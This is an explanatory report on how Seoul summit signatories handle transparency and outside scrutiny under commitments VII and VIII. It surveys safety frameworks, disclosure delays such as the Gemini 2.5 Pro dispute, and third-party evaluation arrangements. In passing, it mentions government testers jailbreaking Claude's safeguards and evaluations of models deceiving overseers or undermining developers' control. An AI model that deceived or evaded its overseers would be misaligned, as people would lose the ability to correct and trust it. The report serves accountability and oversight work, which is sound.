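# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments on Transparency to Governments and Outsiders

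## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises about how companies develop and release the most capable AI models. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have joined since. The first six cover how a company looks for severe risks in its models, how much risk it will accept, and who inside the company is responsible for this. Commitments VII and VIII, listed under Outcome 3, deal with openness. In them the companies promise to tell the public how they are keeping the other six, to share privately what they cannot publish, and to explain what part outsiders play in judging the risks.

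The British and South Korean governments jointly hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online session for world leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second, according to the UK government press release that announced the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The governments signed their own documents, which the Australian Government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the main document, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union only "note" the companies' commitments.

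TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported at the time that the original signatories came from six countries. The UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists new signatories in an entry dated 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them the same day.

| Headquarters | Signed in May 2024 | On the list from February 2025 |
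|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

### Definitions and outcomes

The commitments, archived in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This threshold rises as the leading models improve. A signatory whose best model trails the leaders can argue that it has no frontier model and therefore nothing to report. The British AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute), a government body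 that tests advanced models, knew that some companies might be in this position. Its call for papers for a November 2024 meeting, AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, included a question about what help companies would need if they had not yet produced a frontier system.

A safety framework is a document setting out how a company will manage severe risks from its models. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides the contents of these frameworks into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

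A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Eleven of the twenty signatories have the United States as their home government. None has the United Kingdom, although Britain co-hosted the summit and runs one of the best-known testing bodies. (Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent, Google, is American.) Britain can therefore receive private information under the commitments only as another kind of trusted actor.

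Outcome 1 covers commitments I to V. Companies promise to assess risks across a model's whole life, set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds, set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. Outcome 2 consists of commitment VI, which covers the roles, responsibilities and resources for internal accountability. Outcome 3 consists of the last two commitments, VII and VIII.

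### Commitment VII

In the first sentence of commitment VII, the companies promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)". A framework describes what a company intends to do. To be transparent about implementation, the company also has to disclose what it did: which risks it tested for, how the results compared with its thresholds, and who had the authority to stop a release.

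The commitments are less clear about how early this openness should begin. Commitment I covers the time before and during training, "as appropriate", so VII plausibly does too. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could disclose before a training run begins. The list includes the expected dates, the computing power, whether the training data contain biological sequences, whether the model is likely to approach a risk threshold, and which outside testers the company has hired and for how many weeks. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already hold all this information. These are suggestions, however, and a company that published none of it in advance could still say it had kept to the wording of VII.

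Two exceptions limit the public duty. A company may withhold information if publishing it would "increase risk" or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under the second exception, the company has to weigh commercial sensitivity against what the public would gain. Training dates are one of Belfield's hard cases. Rivals could use them to infer a company's costs and release plans, but schools and job centres could use the advance notice to prepare.

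The wording leaves it unclear whether the same weighing applies to the first exception. If "disproportionate" applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk, however slight, justifies withholding information. If it applies to both exceptions, a company must accept a slight increase in risk when the public benefit is large. Belfield applies the balancing test to commercial information, which is the more natural reading and gives a cautious company more room to withhold information.

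Both exceptions begin with the words "except insofar as", so they should exempt only the harmful part of a disclosure. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* gave a broader reading, reporting that in such cases companies would not have to provide any information to the public. Belfield's treatment of computer security is closer to the wording. Under it, a company could state publicly whether its defences are good enough to meet its commitments, but share their details and the security level it has reached only with trusted actors such as its home government.

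The second sentence of VII covers that private channel. Companies "should still share more detailed information" with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The word "should" makes this duty softer than the public one, which follows the words "They will". The text does not define a trusted actor, and "as appropriate" leaves the company to decide how much to share and when. But the word "still" ties the private duty to the exceptions to the public one, so information too sensitive for the public ought to reach somebody. Competition law is not much of an excuse for withholding information from governments. Belfield notes that antitrust concerns arise when rivals swap sensitive information, and should not arise when a company gives it to a government.

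### Commitment VIII

In commitment VIII, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of a company's models and judging whether its safety framework is adequate and whether the company adheres to it. Outsiders here include academics, governments, civil society and the public.

Testing a model, judging a safety framework and checking that staff follow it are separate jobs. An outside laboratory can test a model for hacking skill without judging whether the company's thresholds are sensible, and a reviewer can find the framework sound without knowing whether the staff follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes adequacy reviews from compliance reviews. It suggests using internal reports, staff interviews and technical records for a thorough compliance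 review, because the people who carry out a framework know far more about it than anyone else, including governments and the company's own board. Naming the laboratories that tested a model therefore answers only the first part of VIII.

Because of the words "if at all", companies only have to explain whether and how they involve outsiders. A company would comply by stating that no outsider had any part in its risk assessment, its framework or the checking of its conduct. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that a framework indicate, "if applicable", how external actors helped to develop it.

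A signatory could satisfy commitment VIII by answering that nobody outside the company is involved, but that answer would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. Under commitment I, risk assessments should take account of outside evaluations as appropriate, and under II, companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted actors. The opening paragraphs also include external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, among the practices that companies affirm. The answer would therefore be public evidence that the signatory had fallen short elsewhere, which is perhaps the best reason for having VIII.

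### Duties in the opening paragraphs

Three promises that belong naturally with transparency are not in Outcome 3. They stand in the paragraphs before commitment I.

The best-known promise is to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. It is the only promise in the document with a deadline, which makes it the easiest to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. The companies' approaches to all three outcomes "may evolve in the future", which allows a company to loosen its framework, but they promised to announce any changes publicly and give their reasons. Finally, they promised to report publicly what their models can do, where the models' limits lie, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate. This promise appears in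 a list of current best practices, alongside cybersecurity and ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and sound.

Where each promise appears in the text affects how a company should be judged. The exceptions in VII apply only to VII, and the opening paragraphs don't repeat them, so a signatory that published no framework could not easily use commercial secrecy as an excuse. A company that missed the French deadline broke a promise made in Seoul, but strictly speaking not one made in Outcome 3.

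### An invented case: a dangerous test result

Suppose an American company is about to release a new model. Its staff test whether the model could help an untrained person produce a biological weapon, a capability that ministers at the summit named as a source of severe risk. They find that the model supplies a missing step in a known procedure, and anyone who read the full test report would learn that step.

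Under VII the company may withhold the step, the questions and the model's answers, since publishing them would increase risk. It must still tell the public that it tested for help with biological weapons, whether the result reached its threshold, and in general terms what safeguards it added. It should share the withheld details with a trusted actor, most obviously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the American government. Under VIII the company has to say whether outsiders took part in its risk assessment, whether outsiders reviewed the framework that contains the threshold, and whether outsiders check that the company follows it.

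The company would breach VII if it said nothing publicly about the biological tests, or if it withheld the result out of embarrassment, which is not one of the two exceptions. It might reply that even a bare statement would attract people with bad intentions, and the text names no one to settle the dispute. Telling no government either would probably be another breach, but the words "should" and "as appropriate" would give the company a defence. It would breach VIII if it didn't say whether outsiders were involved, or if it presented an informal chat with an academic as an independent assessment. It could tell CAISI but not UK AISI, or honestly state that no outsider was involved, without breaching the commitments.

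If a company fails to publish something it promised, readers can see that it is missing from the company's documents. But outsiders won't know whether the company privately shared the details of a test with a government unless the company or the government says so.

### What the text leaves out

Commitment VII sets no timetable, so a company could release a model in March and publish its test results in September without breaking its terms. The text also does not name an office to receive private information. Six months after the summit, AISI was still asking its conference guests what companies should share with the public, with select groups, and only with governments. No body is responsible for checking whether signatories comply, and those that do not comply face no penalty.

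Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said in the UK government's press release that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. That depends on somebody closely reading the documents companies publish. An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, said that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them, and that a company might publish a meaningless one without anybody noticing.

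Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge on the day. He praised in particular the promise to halt models that present extreme risks and the steps towards openness about risk management. He added that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more critical, saying in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that companies hold all the leverage under a voluntary system because "they can simply decide to walk away". When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

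The United States has since moved towards outside checking, but not towards compulsion. In September 2026 six of the Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House pledge that centres on independent audits and internal controls, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Like the Seoul commitments, the pledge is a form of self-regulation.

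## Which companies published a safety framework, and what the documents disclose

Three companies already had a safety framework when they signed up in Seoul. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and keeps an index of these documents, dates the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. OpenAI (2023) issued a "beta" Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models and joined the commitments later, published its framework in July 2024.

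The remaining companies had until the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 to publish, and several used nearly all of that time. Meta (2025) dated its framework 3 February. G42 (2025), an Emirati technology group, announced its own on 6 February, and the change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) dates the first version to 8 February. OpenAI kept its 2023 text for the time being and said in a progress report for the summit, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), that it would publish a revised framework later in the year.

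| Signatory | Framework | First published | Public when the summit opened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 (version 2.0: October 2024) | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 (version 2.0: 4 February 2025) | Yes |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
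| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Probably 9 February 2025 | Very likely |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Unclear |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | February 2025 | Unclear |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Unclear |
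| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Unclear |

The dates for Amazon, Cohere and xAI come from the names of the files METR linked to in March 2025, so the companies may have published on other dates. The xAI file is dated 20 February, nine days after the summit closed, but xAI may have posted an earlier copy. METR's March report includes Naver and NVIDIA but doesn't date their documents, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA met the deadline.

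xAI called its document a draft and expected it to apply to "future models not currently in development". The draft gave risk thresholds as "X%" with an example in brackets, such as 15% on a test of virology skills. xAI planned to replace it within three months. Even if the draft came out in time, it is generous to count the promise as kept, because xAI had no framework in force for any model it was selling or building.

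### The eight that published none

The total has not moved since March 2025. In December 2025 METR still counted twelve companies, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It separately covers IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. In its March report, METR had described both as similar documents written in response to the Seoul commitments. Including them would bring the number of companies with a framework to fourteen, but twelve is the better figure because the companies promised a framework focused on severe risks, and according to METR's index, IBM's summary contains no such framework.

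Publication differed by country. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a safety framework, as did the only Canadian one. None of the three Chinese companies did, nor did Mistral, the only signatory from France, which hosted the summit set as the deadline. The British government added 01.AI and MiniMax to its list only three days before the Paris summit, which partly excuses them for missing the deadline but not for a long delay afterwards. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework by June 2026.

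Magic and G42 published frameworks even though neither had a frontier model. Magic promised to put a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place once its models passed 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. G42 would presume a model safe if it scored below another company's model that evaluators had already found to be well short of the danger level. Both companies could therefore publish before they had anything dangerous to test, and other companies without a frontier model could have done the same.

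METR finds that only nine of the twelve documents set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA set none, and Cohere's framework deals mainly with risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. If a company publishes test results without a threshold, readers cannot tell whether a result should have stopped the release.

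### What the public would learn

Six of the frameworks, as they stood at Paris, show how differently companies understood the duty of openness in commitment VII.

Anthropic made the firmest promise. In the passage METR quotes, it wrote that "We will publicly release key information" about the testing and release of models, including summaries of its internal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The word "will" commits the company to publishing something with each release, though Anthropic decides what is "key" and what is too sensitive. It also promised periodic information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. That information is central to commitment VII because it concerns what staff did, including where they may have broken the policy.

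Microsoft also used "will" in its framework. Information about a model's capabilities and limits, the relevant tests and its risk classification "will be shared publicly", with care to avoid spreading dangerous information and to protect commercially sensitive information. Commitment VII has the same two exceptions, but Microsoft left out the balancing test, so it could withhold any commercially sensitive fact without breaking its own framework.

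Meta wrote that it "plan[s] to continue sharing relevant information" through model cards and research papers. This states only an intention, and it covers no more than Meta was already doing. Meta relied instead on releasing model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, so that outsiders could run their own tests. Outsiders can use the weights to measure a model's abilities, but not to learn which threshold Meta applied or who approved the release. Meta also withheld the detailed steps in its threat scenarios because it was still working out how to balance transparency and security, which is a straightforward use of VII's first exception.

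Meta's framework has another loophole because it defines the models it covers in two ways. The introduction uses the Seoul wording, "match or exceed", but the definition in the appendix covers only models that "exceed" the most advanced ones. Under the appendix definition, the framework would not cover a Meta model that only matched its rivals.

In its report for the Paris summit, OpenAI said it "regularly publishes system cards" and listed six, from the image generator DALL·E 3 to Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. For deep research, a tool it had just introduced, it said it would publish a card "before we expand access". The first users would therefore have the tool before the public had the safety information, which the Seoul text allows.

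Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) commits the company only to publishing substantive revisions of the framework "as appropriate", not to publishing test results. Google may still publish model cards, but the framework does not require it to.

G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* commits the company to annual transparency reports, and anyone can check whether they appear. The company published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) in October, eight months after the framework, and included an entry on the framework.

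### When a government would hear

Only Anthropic committed to telling a government at a defined point. It "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protection than its ASL-2 standard, the baseline safeguards it applied to its models at the time. Because the trigger is what the model can do, Anthropic would have to give notice even if it already had the stronger safeguards in place. But the clause requires only a notice, while under Commitment VII companies are meant to provide "more detailed information", so Anthropic could satisfy its own policy with a short letter and still not meet the Seoul commitment.

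Google DeepMind would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reached one of the company's critical capability levels and posed an "unmitigated" material risk to public safety, and only where sharing would help the development of safe AI. The information "may include" details of the model, test results and plans for reducing the risk. "Aim to" commits Google to an effort at most. The larger weakness is that Google itself judges whether its safeguards are adequate, and the clause doesn't apply if it decides they are.

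OpenAI's 2023 framework, as METR quotes it, says that the company "will also continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". It does not specify what would trigger access, which governments would get it, or the minimum they would get. G42 says it "will proactively engage with government agencies" to help shape safety standards, which has little to do with reporting a dangerous result. Microsoft's and Meta's frameworks include no duty to notify any government.

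In the earlier invented case of a model that supplies a missing step towards a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to tell an American agency if the result meant that the model needed more than the baseline safeguards. Google would aim to do so only if it thought its safeguards had failed to contain the risk. Microsoft and Meta could follow their frameworks fully without telling any government. None of these clauses is as broad as the duty in Commitment VII to share information privately, which does not depend on an emergency.

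### What outsiders would do

Three companies made a firm promise about one of the three jobs in commitment VIII, and each chose a different one.

OpenAI promised that its risk scores "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties", who would either reproduce the test results or review the methods. But an internal advisory group would decide how often audits took place, unless OpenAI's leadership or board requested one, so OpenAI could go years without an audit and not break this commitment.

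Anthropic promised in its policy that about once a year it "will commission a third-party review" of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers would not judge whether its decisions had been right, and the clause does not commit Anthropic to publishing their findings. G42 promised an annual external review of whether its framework was adequate, and its press release also mentions "independent audits".

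The other three used softer language. Google DeepMind "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise, Microsoft involves outside experts "as appropriate", and Meta does so "where appropriate". These phrases are compatible with the words "if at all" in VIII, but they don't give the information VIII calls for, and a reader can't tell from them whether an outsider tested any particular model. On its acknowledgements page, Google thanks METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Safety Institute and several other bodies for their input, which at least identifies outsiders who commented on the framework itself.

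### Revisions since Paris

Most of the large developers have revised their frameworks at least once since the Paris summit, and some have been better than others at publicly explaining why, as the Seoul text requires.

OpenAI issued the second version of its framework in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which explained the changes, promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release", a clearer statement than OpenAI's description of its past habits at Paris. The same revision shortened the list of risks those findings cover, so OpenAI could fully keep this promise and still report on fewer dangers than before. METR's tables show that persuasion and nuclear and radiological weapons were no longer among the main categories, and that AI self-improvement had replaced the broader category of autonomy.

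Google DeepMind (2025) published version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, and said it had drawn on lessons from using the earlier versions. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this was the only version published without a press release, although it merged two areas of risk and added a governance section. Publishing a new version makes the changes public but does not explain the reasons for them.

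Anthropic has revised its policy most often. According to METR, version 3.0 appeared in February 2026, versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April, and version 3.3 in May, and version 3.4 has since replaced them. Under the policy in force at the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic had to publish each new version before it took effect and record the differences in a change log. Under the Seoul text, companies should also explain why they made the changes. Because the policy changes so often, anyone checking a release against it first has to work out which version applied that day.

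Meta's revision changed the most on disclosure. The revised document, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaces the 2025 wording "plan to continue sharing" with "will publish a preparedness report" for each frontier release. The reports are to cover the risk assessment, test results, safeguards, reasons for releasing the model, and the access outside evaluators had. Meta will explain any removals from the reports as far as it safely can. For models used only inside the company, it will give "relevant authorities" a summary of the risks, but only "as appropriate".

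At least one change loosened the text. In 2025 Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development" and apply a table of measures. The equivalent sentence in the new version refers only to the table. But a model now counts as dangerous if it would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, where previously it had to "uniquely enable" one, so more models should qualify. Meta mentions the change of title only briefly and attributes updates, in general terms, to developments in the technology and in its understanding of the risks.

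### When publication became law

Some of these companies must now publish their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks, observes that legislators have begun to use them as a point of reference.

California's Senate Bill 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text METR reproduces, these companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. This is close to a legal version of commitments VII and VIII, with a deadline that the Seoul commitments lack. Every three months, or on another reasonable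 schedule, the companies must also summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but they send these summaries only to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

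The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives regulators much more information than the public. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The public may see only a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, summarises a fuller document written for the Code. A model developer that breaches the Act itself can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

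OpenAI now has two frameworks. It designed the newer one, its official framework under the California law, to meet "baseline legal requirements". The Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go further. The legal duty to comply therefore applies most clearly to the less demanding document, and only OpenAI's voluntary promises restrain it from rewriting the more ambitious one. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for the California law, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists that framework among its references.

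### Intentions and conduct

Commitment VII is about carrying out a framework, which can happen months after a company publishes it. When Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, it aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. For much of that time, the document was public while the practices it described were still partly in preparation. xAI's framework, which was final by December 2025, still lists procedures that the company "may utilize", so readers can't tell from it whether xAI has used any of them.

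The documents that could show whether a company followed its framework come later, with each model. These are the summaries Anthropic promised, Meta's preparedness reports, and the reports California requires. The companies write these documents too. A model card can show that a test took place and that the score fell below the threshold, but readers have to take the company's word that its staff ran the test properly and that nobody moved the threshold after seeing the score.

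## What governments and outside testers were shown

Outside testers can check some of what a company writes about its own models if they get the right model early enough and are free to report what they find. On 29 August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. These agreements did not include the other seven American companies that had signed in Seoul, among them Google, Meta and Microsoft.

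The agreements gave OpenAI and Anthropic something close to the private channel in commitment VII, because an office of their home government would now regularly get access to their models. But commitment VII covers information that a company holds and cannot publish, and testers can measure what a model does without learning what the company's staff found or why they approved the release. The announcement also set no minimum notice, so a company could provide a model a few days before launch.

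The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. Both reports covered biology, hacking and software development. The American testers also tried to get round Claude's safeguards and mostly succeeded, so the agreement evidently did not stop them from publishing a result that embarrassed the developer. The reports came out about four weeks after Claude's release and two weeks after o1's.

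OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. In a survey published that summer by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. It listed the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its testing partners, and said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Readers can't tell from this which institute saw which version, for how long, or what it found that OpenAI left out.

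Private testers have done some of the same work. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's hacking skill, its ability to plan laboratory work, and its tendency to deceive its overseers. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, examined GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and compared it with pre-release versions. These tests help show who takes part in assessing a model's risks, which is the subject of the first part of commitment VIII. Google's handling of this issue in 2025 led to the best-documented dispute over the Seoul commitments so far.

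### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, saying it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google would collect feedback from a limited release and publish a model card when the model went into full production. But according to TIME, Google had opened the model days earlier to everyone on its free tier, an audience in the hundreds of millions.

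Fortune also asked Google whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, and Google did not answer. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted that Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

A model card followed on 16 April, 22 days after release. Fortune counted six pages and TIME counted eight. The card had a brief section on safety and nothing about outside testing. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document detailing specific tests. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them. Google published further technical reports by the end of June, and according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, none named the testers or said whether any government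 had been involved.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises, in an open letter organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the agencies and companies that tested each model, with dates. (Fortune and TIME both misdated the Seoul summit to February 2024.)

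Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said that its models underwent checks by UK AISI and other outsiders as "part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It then told TIME that the outside experts included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that UK AISI had received the model only after its release. Most people would have taken "development process" to mean that UK AISI had seen the model before then.

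### Did Google break its promises?

PauseAI accused Google of explicitly breaching commitment VIII and of violating the spirit of commitment I. The charge under VIII is much stronger.

Under Commitment I, companies promised to assess risks, including before deployment. PauseAI complained mostly about publication, because Google's first report was late and left out external testing. A late report doesn't prove that Google skipped its own tests, which it said it had completed before release. TIME's discovery that UK AISI saw the model only after release is more damaging, since the institute could not have influenced the release decision. However, companies promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and TIME doesn't report when Google's other testers saw the model, so they may have seen it earlier.

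For an American company, the British institute is only another trusted actor under the Seoul text, so it also matters less than the letter implied. Google could share nothing with the institute and still keep to commitment VII by giving the unpublished details to the US government. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because the answer TIME reported named no American agency. Whether Google gave the US government those details matters more for judging its compliance with VII than what the parliamentarians asked about, which was testers in their own country.

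The letter also treated the delay as a failure to honour the commitments. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, objected that Google had promised to report its models' capabilities publicly but not to do so by the day of release. He is correct, and commitment VII doesn't require reporting by then either. But people who hear a company promise to report on its models will reasonably expect the report in time to be useful, and a company that wanted an extra month could have said so. Stein-Perlman later conceded that Google had, on balance, not fully complied over Gemini 2.5, but maintained that Meta and xAI were far worse at publishing test results.

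Commitment VIII sets no deadline either, so Google could argue that it explained itself in the end. But VIII requires only an explanation, and Google didn't give one when reporters asked directly or in the model card. By using the phrase "third-party external testers", Google confirmed that outsiders had taken part, but it didn't explain how, and it still said nothing about governments. Google gave the names to a magazine five months after release. When PauseAI drew up its charge, it was right that Google was in breach, though Google had partly corrected this by the end of August.

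Other signatories were late too. OpenAI published the safety report for Deep Research 22 days after launching the tool in February 2025, the same delay as for Google's first model card. TIME reported at the end of August that xAI had still released no report for Grok 4, which came out in July. OpenAI said it would publish no report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI, so that argument, if correct, would exempt GPT-4.1 entirely, while Google's "experimental" label could at most postpone the duty to report.

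### Reviews of whether companies follow their frameworks

Even if Google had published a full model card on the first day, readers wouldn't have known whether its staff had followed its safety framework. Checking this is the last of the three jobs in commitment VIII, and Homewood and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies hire outsiders to do it. In the cheapest version, one of the big accounting firms would read the company's published policies and organisation charts, and the company would announce only that a review had taken place. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts would examine the company's systems and records every year. The company would publish a summary, give the detailed results privately to key parties, and delay some of its plans until it complied in the most important areas.

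A minimal disclosure would do little for the public. A company could truthfully state under Commitment VIII that an outsider had reviewed its compliance without saying whether it had passed.

Homewood and colleagues also warn that reviewers can leak or misuse what they see. For example, an Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access the bank Capital One's data. They add that employees may be guarded with a reviewer, although they sometimes disclose problems they have kept from their managers.

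The paper lists Anthropic and G42 as the two companies that had promised compliance reviews, but in its framework G42 promises only a review of adequacy.

METR (2026) has since done a different kind of review for Anthropic, examining the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of models automating AI research. METR described its review process in an appendix and later updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The review is a useful test of Anthropic's argument about how dangerous its models are, but a company can make a sound argument about risk and still skip a step its policy requires.

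Early in 2026, METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR examine the most capable models in internal use, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

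### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Part of their role would be to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The quoted phrase is nearly the wording of commitment VIII. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access the same month.

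Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. The company's reason closely follows commitment VII: some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so outsiders see it in private and publish their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

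| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six staff | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Its findings, with no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and decides what falls into them. |
| Apollo Research, six staff for four months | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
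| Transluce, for six weeks | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A report under its own editorial control. OpenAI may request redactions, and results on models used only internally stay private. |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay. |
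| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons from the work, under the same general terms. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. |

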